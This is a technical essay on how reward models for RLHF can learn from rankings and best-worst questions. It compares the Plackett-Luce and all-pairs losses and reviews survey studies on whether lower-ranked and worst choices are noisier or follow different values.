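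Theory for smaller samples is less settled. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the error grows with K for the full likelihood but not for the pairs, a difference they attribute to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, object that such guarantees don't improve with longer rankings, and can even get worse, although longer rankings contain more information. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from rankings, reports that Lee, Yi and Oh showed longer rankings can help if one selects informative sets to rank, but that their pairwise method still ran faster and performed better than the Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings. Evidently, other factors can outweigh a 14% theoretical advantage in practice.

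### Where the weight falls

The two losses also differ in how much they rely on each part of the ranking. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The top response is the higher-placed one in 8 of them, the second in 7, and so on down to 1 for the eighth. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives $m(2K-m-1)/2$ as the number of pairs that the top $m$ of $K$ positions determine. The top four therefore determine 26 pairs, and the remaining 10 are all among the bottom five responses.

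The full likelihood has eight softmax terms, one for each stage. Half of them are for choices among the bottom five responses, compared with 28% of the terms in the all-pairs loss.

| Place being filled | Pairs in the all-pairs loss | Stages in the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 of 36 (22%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| 2nd to 4th | 18 of 36 (50%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| 5th to 8th | 10 of 36 (28%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

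Khetan and Oh make the connection between the two losses explicit by multiplying each pair settled at position $p$ by $1/(K-p)$. With nine responses, the eight pairs won by the top response count for one eighth each, and the last pair counts in full. Every stage then has a total weight of one, as in the full likelihood. In simulations where people listed their top choices from sets of 128 items, this weighting was as accurate as the full likelihood and more accurate than equal weights. With complete rankings of ten items, Zhao and Xia found the weighting faster but somewhat less precise than a method designed to approximate the full likelihood.

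The full likelihood gives the later stages more relative weight than the all-pairs loss does. This is efficient if those stages are as reliable as the model assumes, but harmful if they are noisier. In an extreme case, labelers ranking nine responses follow the model for the first four places and order the last five at random. If some feature of the text, such as whether it includes an example, has a small effect on the reward, each loss estimates that effect as a weighted average of the true value, from the first four stages, and zero, from the last four. A stage with $m$ responses left has a weight of $m-1$ in the all-pairs loss and $1-1/m$ in the full likelihood, so the all-pairs loss would recover 72% of the true effect and the full likelihood only 56%.

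So the loss that is more efficient under the standard model is also more affected by noise at the bottom of the ranking. The all-pairs loss would still understate the effect by more than a quarter. The example also assumes that the noise comes from the later choices. If labelers instead misjudge bad responses in general, some will end up near the top, and the errors will spread to the other 26 pairs.

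One possible remedy, based on Zhao and Xia's rule, is to give the later stages less weight or drop them. Under Plackett-Luce this loses some precision but leaves the estimates consistent. It is riskier if the errors are normally distributed. Zhao and Xia proved that the only consistent split in that case includes every pair with equal weight, even when the formula for the pair probabilities is correct. Reducing the weight of the lower ranks would then distort the rewards even if those ranks were no noisier than the top.

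## What does a best-worst question add, and are worst choices as reliable as best ones?

If labelers start to guess in the middle of a ranking, researchers can avoid asking about the middle. A best-worst question asks someone to pick only the best and worst items in a set. Its supporters argue that these two answers determine the order of most pairs in a small set, and that people spot extremes more easily than they sort the items in between. The first claim is easy to check with arithmetic, but studies disagree about the second.

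The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed the best-worst question around 1990. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) traces it to work in mathematical psychology by Luce and Marley in the 1960s. In 1992, Finn and Louviere applied it to public worries about food safety. Polls had found high levels of concern, but a government department couldn't tell from a high rating what to do about it. A best-worst question asks people to name the most and least important issue, so they can't rate everything as very important.

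Marley and Louviere (2005) later developed the theory in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, working out several families of models for the answers. Market researchers adopted the method partly because people differ in how they use rating scales, according to *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of a book on best-worst questions.

### What the question can compare

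In the simplest form, people choose the best and worst items from a set, such as words or policy issues. Each item has one value to estimate and usually appears in several sets. A second form shows a single product or service and asks for its best and worst features. Marley, Flynn and Louviere developed models for this form in *Probabilistic models of set-dependent and attribute-level best–worst choice*. In RLHF, this would mean asking a labeler what is best and worst about one response, which might produce useful criticism but wouldn't show whether another response was better.

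In the remaining form, people choose among whole products that each combine several features. This is the closest match to comparing responses, because the labeler judges features such as accuracy, length and politeness together. Each response also usually appears in only one set, so the reward model has to learn from the text which features matter, much as an economist uses choices among train journeys to estimate how much price and comfort matter.

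### Five pairs out of six

If a labeler picks A as the best of four responses and D as the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C is missing. In general, the best response wins $K-1$ pairs and the worst loses $K-1$, but the pair between them belongs to both counts, so the answer settles

$$2(K-1) - 1 = 2K-3$$

of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. That is all 3 pairs for three responses, 5 of 6 for four, and 15 of 36 for nine.

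Asking for the best and *second-best* responses settles $2K-3$ pairs, the same number as asking for the best and worst, because the winner beats $K-1$ responses and the runner-up beats $K-2$. The figure that advocates of best-worst questions often cite, five out of six pairs when $K=4$, is therefore not a reason to ask about the worst response in particular. Asking for the worst response is better only if people can choose it more easily or more accurately than the second best.

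The pairs from a best-worst answer also contain overlapping information, as they do in a full ranking. If all responses have equal rewards and both choices follow softmax, the five pairs from a set of four contain about as much information as 2.8 independent comparisons, and the fifteen pairs from a set of nine contain about as much as 3.5. A full ranking of nine contains about as much as 12.3, so a best-worst answer on nine responses orders 42% of the pairs but provides 29% of the information.

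Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs that a best-worst answer settles also introduces a small bias, because the ranking itself determines which pairs are missing. Suppose labelers follow Plackett-Luce, A has a reward of 1 and all other responses have a reward of 0. A's estimated lead is then 1.08 using the five settled pairs from sets of four, and 1.23 using the fifteen from sets of nine. Fitting a likelihood for the whole answer avoids this bias.

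Repeating the question produces a complete ranking from both ends. The labeler picks the best and worst of nine responses, then the best and worst of the remaining seven, then of five, then of three. The four rounds settle 15, 11, 7 and 3 pairs, which add up to all 36. The labeler ranks the middle responses last, when the fewest are left to compare.

### Two models of one answer

The best-known model of a best-worst answer treats it as one choice of a *pair*. Under this maximum difference model, or maxdiff, the labeler tends to pick the best and worst responses that are furthest apart in reward:

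$$P(i \text{ best},\, j \text{ worst}) = \frac{e^{r_i-r_j}}{\sum_{k \ne l} e^{r_k-r_l}}$$

Four responses give twelve possible answers, since any of the four can be best and any of the other three worst. With rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B, C and D, the probability that a labeler picks A as best and D as worst is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{22.91} = \frac{7.39}{22.91} \approx 0.32$$

The same formula describes a labeler who picks a best response by softmax and, independently, a worst response by softmax with the signs of the rewards reversed. If both picks are the same response, the labeler makes both picks again. In this example that happens 15% of the time, and is equally likely for each of the four responses. Discarding these cases raises A's chance of being chosen as best from 58% to 64%. So the maxdiff model predicts slightly different best choices than a model of a labeler asked only for the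 best.

The other main model has two stages. The labeler chooses the best response by softmax, removes it, and chooses the worst of the rest by softmax with reversed signs:

$$P(A \text{ best}) \times P(D \text{ worst of } B, C, D) = 0.579 \times 0.506 \approx 0.29$$

A labeler who removes the worst response first puts A and D in the same places with probability $0.474 \times 0.629 \approx 0.30$. The ordinary rank-ordered logit, with B and C tied in the middle, gives 0.31. These four probabilities are close, but they assume different things about what the labeler did, and the choice of assumption affects how noisy each answer appears. The names can also cause confusion, because many software packages call the two-stage model "MaxDiff".

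Swapping best with worst and reversing the signs of the rewards leaves maxdiff's probabilities unchanged, which is not true of the rank-ordered logit. Given the sets that people saw, maxdiff's best-fitting rewards depend only on how many times each item was chosen as best minus how many times it was chosen as worst. *Models of best–worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* proves a similar result for products with several features.

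The middle responses affect training too. If maxdiff is the loss and the labeler answers "A best, D worst", a training step raises A's reward by 0.40 and lowers D's by 0.54. It also raises C's by 0.19, because C had a 29% chance of being chosen as worst and wasn't. It lowers B's by 0.05, because B's predicted chance of being best was slightly higher than its chance of being worst.

Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst*, compared how well these models fit answers from 916 British rail commuters and 391 rail and bus commuters, who picked the best and worst of three journeys. In the rail data, the best-first and worst-first models fit about equally well, and both fit better than maxdiff. In the rail and bus data, the worst-first model fit clearly better than the others. With three options, best-first is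 the ordinary rank-ordered logit and worst-first is its reversed version, so the result may reflect the shape of the commuters' errors rather than the order in which they decided.

### Evidence that people are surer about the worst

Worst choices could differ from best ones in two ways. People could apply the same values with more noise, which lowers the scale and shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor. Or they could use different values when picking the worst option than when picking the best, which changes the ratios between the coefficients.

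Scarpa, Notaro and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring scale effects of best/worst rank ordered choice data*, found support for best-worst questions in a survey of 107 visitors to an Alpine valley in northern Italy. In the summer of 2008, interviewers asked the visitors to rank plans for the valley's mountain pastures. The plans differed in landscape, biodiversity, historic buildings, traditional dairy production and the entry fee. Each visitor ranked sixteen sets of five plans, choosing the best, then the worst, then the second best, then the second worst.

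Scarpa and colleagues expected the first choices to be harder because they come from the largest sets, but easier because they concern the extremes. To see which effect was stronger, they converted the answers into ordinary top-down rankings and estimated a scale for each stage. Relative to a scale of 1 for the final stage, which separates fourth place from fifth, the scale was 1.27 for first place, 0.82 for second and 0.67 for third. Choices were therefore least noisy at the top and bottom of the ranking.

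When the researchers allowed tastes to differ among visitors, the scale for first place was no longer clearly higher than the scale for the final stage, but the two middle stages were still noisier, with scales of 0.78 and 0.54. In their published 2011 article, Scarpa and colleagues again concluded that the evidence supported the method.

However, one of the five options was always to abandon the pastures, which most visitors disliked, so the worst option was easy to spot in many sets. Labelers choosing the worst of several competent answers from one model would not have such an obvious choice. Visitors' rankings also became less noisy with practice, then noisier again, presumably because people got tired. In the model that allowed tastes to differ, the scale, which is higher when there is less noise, was 2.3 times as high in a visitor's eleventh ranking as in the first, and then it fell.

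Collins and Rose found the same pattern when they modeled the worst choice directly with reversed utilities, according to Giergiczny and colleagues. In *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014) used a national US survey about hair care concerns and concluded that respondents are more likely to identify the worst item first and then the best. Coefficients were larger for the later choice, and larger still when the question asked for the worst. They took this to mean that people are surer about what they like least.

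But Dyachenko and colleagues also found that best and worst choices come from different processes, contrary to the assumption in widely used models, so their results don't justify treating the two answers as interchangeable.

### The pattern can come from the analysis

Giergiczny and colleagues designed a more direct test. Over a month, 822 students at the University of Warsaw ranked sets of four holidays, which differed in price, length, accommodation and other features. In some sessions they repeatedly picked the best remaining holiday, and in others they picked the best, then the worst, then the better of the two left. Both methods give a complete ranking, so the researchers could analyze each set of rankings as if it had come from either method.

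The estimated noise depended on the analysis and hardly at all on the question asked. In the table, the first choice's scale is set to 1 by convention, and each range covers the rankings from both types of session.

| Rankings analyzed as | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, best, best | 1 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Best, worst, best | 1 | 1.00 to 1.02 | 0.56 to 0.57 |

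The bottom row includes rankings from sessions in which nobody asked the students for the worst holiday, so that row alone doesn't show that they found the worst as easy to identify as the best.

Fitting the wrong model can produce this pattern even when the noise is constant. Suppose labelers rank the four example responses by a single set of utilities with Gumbel errors, as the rank-ordered logit assumes, but an analyst models each ranking as a best choice, then a worst choice, then a best choice from the remaining two. With the rewards held at their true values, the best-fitting scale is about 1.2 for the worst choice and 0.6 for the last choice. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the labelers were unusually sure about the worst response and unsure about the middle two.

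One cause is that the Gumbel distribution is lopsided, so a good response seldom falls to the bottom by bad luck. The middle of the ranking looks noisier because the two responses left there have both finished above the one in last place. C is closer to D than B is, so C needs a luckier draw than B to finish above D, and this narrows the gap between B and C when both do.

Unlike this constant-noise example, the students' rankings were somewhat noisier after the first choice even in the top-down analysis, with scales of about 0.83 to 0.87. Multiplying those scales by 1.2 and 0.6 gives roughly 1.0 and 0.5, close to the bottom row of the table. The match is partly luck, since I made up the four rewards, but it suggests that the high scale for worst choices needn't reflect anything about the students.

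This doesn't fully explain the Alpine result, because Scarpa and colleagues used the top-down analysis and still found that the final stage was less noisy than the middle. It is a stronger objection to studies that model the worst choice with reversed utilities, as Collins and Rose did. The shape of the errors could also explain some of the larger coefficients that Dyachenko and colleagues found for worst choices. They also fitted a version with normal errors and considered both versions plausible.

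### Asking different people for the best and the worst

In the studies above, the same people chose both the best and the worst, so the researchers had to make assumptions about the order of the two choices. A British experiment avoided this by giving the two questions to different people, all of whom had chronic pain. Both groups considered the same twelve sets of three pain-management programs. One group of 156 picked only the best program in each set, and the other group of 155 picked only the worst.

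The worst choices were noisier, with a scale about 0.83 times that of the best choices. Lopsided Gumbel errors can't explain this, because if people ranked the programs by one set of utilities with these errors, a reversed softmax would make the worst choices look *less* noisy, as in the example above. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence here that worst choices can be less reliable.

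A scale of 0.83 is a modest reduction. If a labeler prefers the better of two responses 73% of the time, the lower scale would reduce that to about 70% for the same reward gap. The result comes from one topic, and the experimenters suggested that worst choices might be easier when people compare states of ill health. Whether it is easier to identify a bad chatbot answer than a good one probably depends on how bad the worst answer is.

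### Different values for choosing and rejecting

Extra noise in worst choices is fairly easy to correct by estimating a separate scale for them. A difference in values between best and worst choices is harder to correct, because no single set of rewards then fits both.

Economists test whether best and worst choices reflect the same preferences by comparing willingness to pay. They divide the coefficient on a feature, such as a nicer hotel, by the coefficient on price to get the amount people would pay for that feature. The scale multiplies both coefficients, so it cancels. The same test would work for any two features of a response. If accuracy matters twice as much as brevity when labelers choose the best response, it should also matter twice as much when they choose the worst.

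In the chronic pain experiment, best and worst choices gave different estimates of what people would pay for two of the program's features. People choosing the best program were willing to pay about £16 a week for information relevant to them, compared with £9 among those choosing the worst. For suggestions that fit their current situation, the figures were £22 and £15. There was no clear difference for the other two features, a program built around the person's own goals and a friendly manner.

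The students' holiday choices also failed the test. In the best-worst sessions, willingness to pay differed between the best and the worst choice for 8 of 16 features, and was higher in the best choice for six and lower for two. Giergiczny and colleagues found that a model with separate coefficients for each stage fit much better than one that changed only the scale.

With more than 38,000 rankings in each format, even small differences would be statistically significant, so the effect on the final estimates is more informative than significance. When the researchers combined all the stages of the best-worst data and allowed only the scale to differ, the estimates matched those from first choices alone for 12 of the 16 features. For the other four, they differed by a fifth to a quarter on average. Repeatedly choosing the best option also gave different estimates for four features.

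Among the British rail commuters, the differences were larger. The estimated effects of Wi-Fi and ticket type changed sign between the best and worst choices, although some of these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the rail and bus commuters, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored using one set of values for both best and worst choices. But these commuters still gave more weight to average delay when choosing the best route, and more to crowding and how often delays occurred when choosing the worst. Giergiczny and colleagues suggest that people may concentrate on bad experiences when they reject something, but they couldn't test this with their survey.

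If labelers behave the same way, they might reject a response because of a factual error and choose among the sound ones by style. A reward model trained on both answers would learn a compromise between the two sets of values. That would be a mistake if the only aim were to predict which response people like most. But a reward model also has to recognize bad responses during reinforcement learning, so it should also learn what people reject. Giergiczny and colleagues similarly say that their objection matters less to researchers who want to describe preferences across the whole range.

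Other evidence is consistent with best and worst choices reflecting a single underlying value for each option, rather than separate values. Giergiczny and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hawkins and others, who modeled each choice as a race in which evidence for every option builds up until one reaches a threshold. Best and worst choices among whole products were mirror images, so Hawkins and colleagues supported combining the two answers to get more precise estimates.

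### Does the extra question spoil the first answer?

One response to these problems is to ask for both best and worst choices, then discard the worst choices whenever they don't fit. This works only if asking for the worst choice doesn't change which option respondents pick as best.

In the chronic pain experiment, a third group of 517 people picked both the best and the worst program. Their best choices had a scale about 14% lower than those of people who picked only the best. This group also seemed to take shortcuts. A model that sorted people by which features they considered put 92% of the group in a class that ignored cost, compared with 64% of those asked only for the best.

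These figures are less secure than the comparison between best-only and worst-only answers. The experimenters recruited the larger group four months earlier, and it contained more women and more people on low incomes. They could adjust for these differences only in the analysis. Also, someone who ignores cost gives much the same answers as someone who considers it but cares very little about it.

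The results from the Warsaw students are more reassuring. Giergiczny and colleagues counted how often each holiday took each place under the two methods, and found that 94% of first places and 86% of complete rankings matched. These figures compare totals across all the students, so they don't show that individuals repeated their own rankings this reliably. They do suggest that asking for the worst holiday after the best, instead of the second best, hardly changed the overall results.

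*Two for the price of one* (2022) reached a different conclusion. The study randomly assigned people to choose the best and worst options, choose the best and second best, or rank all the options. Preferences differed between the three methods, even after allowing for differences in scale. Preferences inferred from first choices also differed from those inferred from second choices.

In a third type of session, the Warsaw students could build their rankings in any order. They picked the best remaining holiday at every step in 73% of cases, and alternated between best and worst in only 11%. If people found the best and worst options much easier to spot than the rest, we would expect more of them to remove the worst option early. Giergiczny and colleagues note, though, that students may not have clicked on the options in the order they thought of them. A student may have noticed the worst holiday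 before clicking on the best.

### Best-worst questions against rating scales

Annotators who label text for language research use best-worst questions mainly as an alternative to scores, and the evidence favors best-worst questions over scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, collected judgments of how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. Some annotators scored each term from −4 to 4, while others saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative.

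A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times annotators picked it as most positive, minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the annotations in half at random, scored the terms from each half, and checked how closely the two orders agreed. With all the data, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst questions and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst questions needed 30% as many annotations as ratings to reach 0.95.

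The difference was much greater for difficult phrases. Positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", had a reliability of 0.79 with best-worst questions but 0.17 with ratings. When annotators rated a term a second time, between a few minutes and a few days later, they gave a different score in 37% of cases. Since a chatbot's response is far more complex than a two-word phrase, these results are a good reason to prefer comparisons over the 1-to-7 scores that InstructGPT's labelers also gave.

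The scores combine best and worst choices, so the experiment isn't evidence that worst choices are as reliable as best ones. It also doesn't compare best-worst questions with full rankings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched best-worst questions and rating scales by number of annotations, and counted a best-worst answer about four terms as one annotation, the same as a rating of one term. They didn't measure effort. Reading four long responses takes about four times as long as reading one, so the savings for RLHF would be smaller than 70%, and might disappear.

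Reliability also varies with the material. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used best-worst questions to judge how closely the two sentences in a pair are related in meaning, in several African and Asian languages, and reported reliabilities from 0.64 to 0.96. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) automates best-worst annotation of the intensity of emotion in text.

One advantage of ratings is that they can show that every item in a set is bad. A best-worst answer looks the same whether the four responses are all excellent or all useless. Sawtooth Software's *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* recommends an "anchored" version for such cases, which places the items relative to a threshold, such as whether the person would buy the product. For a reward model, the threshold might be whether the labeler would accept the response.

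## Do survey respondents rank lower alternatives with more noise?

In most surveys that researchers have checked, the lower part of a ranking looks noisier than the top, but the difference varies widely. Among Stockholm bus commuters, the scale of the last choice was a fifth to a quarter of the first choice's. In a survey of physicians, the scale fell by about 5% in the later choices. In several surveys, people also seemed to apply different values when ranking the lower alternatives, which extra noise can't explain.

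### Testing the top of a ranking against the rest

If the rank-ordered logit is right, estimates from first choices alone should agree with those from the top two places or the whole ranking, apart from sampling error, and the extra ranks should only add precision. *Efficiency Gains in Rank‐ordered Multinomial Logit Models* shows this gain in precision analytically and by simulation.

When Chapman and Staelin added ranks in 1982, the sampling error fell as expected, but the estimates also changed. They thought lower ranks were more likely to be random, so using them would make the estimates more precise but less reliable. They used a pooling test to decide which ranks to combine.

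In its likelihood-ratio form, the test fits the model three times: to the top choices, to the lower choices, and to both together with a single set of coefficients. Each fit has a log-likelihood $L$, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the choices people made. Two separate fits always do at least as well as the joint one because they have more coefficients to adjust. The test statistic measures how much better they do:

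$$LR = 2\,(L_{\text{top}} + L_{\text{lower}} - L_{\text{pooled}})$$

If the same coefficients apply throughout, this number follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra coefficient in the separate fits. A value above the 5% threshold is evidence against pooling.

Suppose labelers make 200 choices between two responses near the top of their rankings and 200 between two others near the bottom, and the responses in each pair are one point apart in reward. They pick the better response 146 times at the top (73%) and 124 times at the bottom (62%). The separate fits have log-likelihoods of −116.7 and −132.8, and the pooled fit has −252.2. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 5.5, above the threshold of 3.84 for one extra coefficient, so the test rejects pooling. With 50 choices in each group and the same percentages, the statistic would be only 1.4, so a small survey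 can easily miss a real difference.

*Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) uses another test, which compares estimates of the same coefficient from top choices and from full rankings. Using the full ranking makes the estimate more precise if the model is right but misleading if it isn't, while lower ranks can't distort the estimate from top choices. If the model is right, the variance of the difference between the estimates equals the difference between their variances. For example, if the top choices give a coefficient of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.15, and the full ranking gives 0.70 with a standard error of 0.08, the gap of 0.30 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15^2 - 0.08^2} \approx 0.13$. The gap is more than twice its standard error, which would be unlikely if the model were right.

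### A scale for each stage

Hausman and Ruud applied their methods to rankings of eight options for mobile and portable telephones. As they added lower ranks, the estimated coefficients shrank toward zero, which we would expect if the lower choices were noisier. They concluded that people rank their top choices more carefully.

They also proposed a model that allows for the extra noise. At stage $m$, it multiplies every reward by a scale $\lambda_m$:

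$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{m=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\lambda_m r_{(m)}}}{\sum_{j=m}^{K} e^{\lambda_m r_{(j)}}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1$$

Fixing the first scale at 1 sets the unit for the rewards, so the other scales measure noise relative to the first choice. In the running example, where A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5 lower the probability of the ranking ABCD from 0.183 to 0.148. Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, note that writing each scale as an exponential and estimating the exponent keeps the scales positive.

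Researchers can estimate these scales because the model assumes the same rewards at every stage. As with best and worst choices, a fall in scale shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, while a change in values alters the ratios between coefficients. Researchers therefore need at least two features to distinguish the two.

### Bus cards along a metre stick

The most detailed estimates by rank come from a study for Stockholm's transport authority. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, analyzed home interviews with about 300 bus commuters. Each commuter completed three ranking tasks in random order, covering bus service, bus stops and vehicles. Each task had nine cards, and each card described a fare and three other features. The interviewer put the best imaginable combination at one end of a metre stick and the worst at the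 other, and the commuter arranged the nine cards between them.

Nine cards give eight stages. Bradley and Daly estimated one set of coefficients for each task, with a separate scale for each stage:

| Place being filled | Bus service | Bus stops | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
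| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7th | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The scale declines a lot, but in each task at least one stage has a higher scale than the stage before it. If a difference between two cards would lead 73% of people to prefer the better one at the first stage, the same difference would lead only about 55% or 56% to do so by the eighth place.

Adding the seven scales improved the fit far more than chance would, with likelihood-ratio statistics of 176, 139 and 234 against a 5% threshold of 14. To check that their method didn't create the pattern, Bradley and Daly repeated the analysis on artificial rankings generated from the fitted model with the same noise at every stage. None of the estimated scales differed significantly from 1, and the likelihood-ratio statistics were between 4 and 12. However, the artificial rankings used Gumbel errors, so the check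 doesn't address Yan and Yoo's argument that a different error distribution can make respondents with constant noise look noisier at lower ranks.

The bus stop scales can be used to calculate how much the noise at each stage shrinks an estimated coefficient. Suppose a feature has a small effect and its true coefficient is the one that governs first choices. Weighting each stage by its information, as in the earlier example of nine responses, gives an estimate of about 82% of the true coefficient at a ranking depth of two, 63% at four, and 51% with all eight stages. The all-pairs loss, which puts more weight on the top of the ranking, would recover about 59%. Bradley and Daly's estimates are close to this calculation. Their single-scale coefficients for the two fare rises, a bus shelter and real-time information were 48% to 67% of their values in the model with a scale for each stage.

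Because the coefficients shrank by different amounts, the choice of model changed some conclusions about what passengers wanted. Avoiding a change of bus was worth about as much as a 20% shorter journey in the single-scale model, but more than twice that in the model with separate scales. In the vehicle task, the single-scale model implied that commuters would reject a 20% fare rise in return for buses that were clean inside and out, while the model with separate scales implied they would accept it.

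### When the values change too

Ratios between coefficients can shift in this way even if people apply the same values throughout. The effect of a feature that varies mostly among the poor options is estimated mainly from noisy choices, so it shrinks more than the effect of a feature that varies among the good ones. Estimating the scales corrects for this. But when Bradley and Daly fitted separate coefficients for each stage, the fit improved again, by 108 to 180 log-likelihood units for 30 to 42 extra coefficients in each task. In the artificial rankings, the same step gained only 11 to 22 units, no more than chance would produce. So the commuters' lower choices seem to have differed from their first choices in more than noise.

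Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi found significant differences in coefficients between ranks in *Analysis of the reliability of preference ranking data*. (Bradley and Daly cite a 1991 version and Yan and Yoo a 1992 version, with different page numbers.) According to Yan and Yoo, most coefficients shrank at lower ranks, as they would with more noise. But some of the constants for particular alternatives, which capture an option's average appeal beyond its measured features, grew, as they did in some other studies. A lower scale would have shrunk these constants too, so a separate scale for each rank may not be enough to explain the differences. Ben-Akiva and colleagues also discussed treating a ranking as a series of separate choices, in which people can change how they decide as they go.

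The survey of physicians separates the two kinds of change most clearly. Allison and Christakis used a questionnaire that asked 475 physicians to rank eight life-sustaining therapies, from the one they were most likely to withdraw from a patient to the one they were least likely to. Nine didn't answer and 53 ranked all the therapies equally, which left 413 usable rankings. Physicians were most willing to withdraw blood products and least willing to withdraw intravenous fluids.

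Allison and Christakis split each ranking after fourth place and let the value of each therapy differ between the early and late choices. The test clearly rejected a single set of values, with a chi-square of 74.3 against a 5% threshold of 14.1. The values would have moved closer together if the late choices had simply been noisier, but the standard deviation of the eight values barely changed, from 0.810 for the early choices to 0.767 for the late ones.

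Instead, the popular therapies scored lower in the late choices, while the unpopular ones stayed the same or fell. All scores were relative to antibiotics, which the researchers had fixed at zero. The simplest explanation is that antibiotics themselves rose in the late choices, which would make everything else appear to fall. Allison and Christakis didn't see enough decline in quality to discard the late choices, since the order of the therapies was roughly the same in both halves.

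Discounting the late choices would do little for the physicians' data, because those choices had hardly any extra noise. A researcher couldn't learn this from whether the pooling test rejected, since the result was the same for the physicians and the bus commuters.

In an American experiment, 202 participants ranked seven fruit products, mostly kinds of pomegranate, together with the option of buying nothing. A random draw that favored higher-ranked products could oblige them to buy one. The coefficients also shifted in this experiment, even between the first choice and the second. But choices below the "buy nothing" option were significantly noisier than those above it only when the analysis used the complete ranking.

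### Surveys with little or no decline

The results of two studies described earlier fall between those for the physicians and the bus commuters. The Warsaw students' choices were only slightly noisier after the first, and the Alpine visitors' choices were noisiest in the middle of the ranking.

The surveys differ in many ways, so we can only guess why the commuters' scales fell so much further. The number of options may be part of the reason, since the students ranked four holidays and the commuters nine cards, although the physicians ranked almost as many, with eight therapies. The physicians' questionnaire also let them give the same rank to therapies they considered equal, and 203 of the 413 did so. Respondents who can declare a tie don't have to guess an order that the likelihood would then count as a preference. The commuters' analysis treated every card as having its own place. If ties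 explain part of the difference, InstructGPT's labelers, who could also tie responses, may have produced less noise at the bottom than a forced ranking would have.

*Would You Choose Your Preferred Option?* (Caparrós Gass, Oviedo Pro and Campos Palacín, 2008) tested only the first places in rankings, although it is often cited in this literature as evidence that rankings are reliable. Respondents evaluated programs for replanting cork oaks in southern Spain. Some chose their favorite option from each set, and others ranked the options. The choices and the first places in the rankings gave statistically indistinguishable estimates of people's preferences and of how much they would pay.

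The results in the *AJAE appendix for 'Would you choose your preferred option?'* (2007) show little sign of a difference. About 450 people in each group answered eight sets of three options. In one version of the model, the test statistic for a difference in coefficients was 8.8, below the significance threshold of 16.9, and the statistic for a difference in scale was 0.9, below the threshold of 3.8. A difference in scale did appear among respondents whose answers to a follow-up question suggested they had found the task difficult.

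So asking for a ranking need not distort the first choice, at least with three options. The comparison used only first places, so it could not detect guessing in the lower ranks. The result also may not extend to longer rankings. Ahmed, in *Are ranking preferences information methods comparable with the choice experiment information*, reports that Akaichi and colleagues confirmed the Spanish finding in 2013 but found larger differences between choices and rankings as the number of options grew.

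*Comparing results of ranking conjoint analyses, best worst scaling, and discrete choice* compared choices, rankings and best-worst questions with real purchases. The three formats gave different coefficients but similar estimates of willingness to pay. Differences in scale would produce this pattern, since scale cancels out of willingness to pay. Like the Spanish study, it compared question formats, so it is only indirect evidence about noise within one ranking.

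### Fatigue, indifference and unfamiliar options

The usual explanation for noisier lower ranks is that ranking many options is hard work and people stop trying. Bradley and Daly looked for fatigue separately, in a survey for Dutch Railways. About 240 travelers chose repeatedly between two train services that differed in fare, journey time, number of changes and comfort. After an easy warm-up question, the software presented the pairs in random order.

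The travelers' choices became noisier as the interview went on. With the scale set to 1 for the second choice, it fell to 0.69 by the eighth and 0.37 by the twelfth. The last few figures are less reliable because the interview ended once the software could work out a person's full ordering, so only some travelers made that many choices. Bradley and Daly suggested stopping after about ten comparisons.

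Unlike the bus rankings, the train choices gave nearly the same priorities whether or not the model allowed for the extra noise. The estimated value of an hour's travel time was 11.60 guilders with a single scale and 11.56 with a scale for each choice. Separate coefficients for each choice brought only a small improvement, which Bradley and Daly judged not significant, though it was borderline at the usual 5% level. The noise had little effect because the choices came in random order. A tired traveler was as likely to be comparing two good trains as two bad ones, so fatigue affected all the features about equally, whereas in a ranking the noisy choices are always among the options the person likes least.

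Fatigue is also a poor explanation for most of the decline in the bus rankings. The eighth choice between trains had a scale of 0.69, while the eighth stage of the bus rankings had scales of 0.19 to 0.24. This comparison is rough because the surveys covered different topics. But commuters could also place their cards along the stick in any order, so they might have started with the choice between the two lowest cards, which the model treats as the eighth stage.

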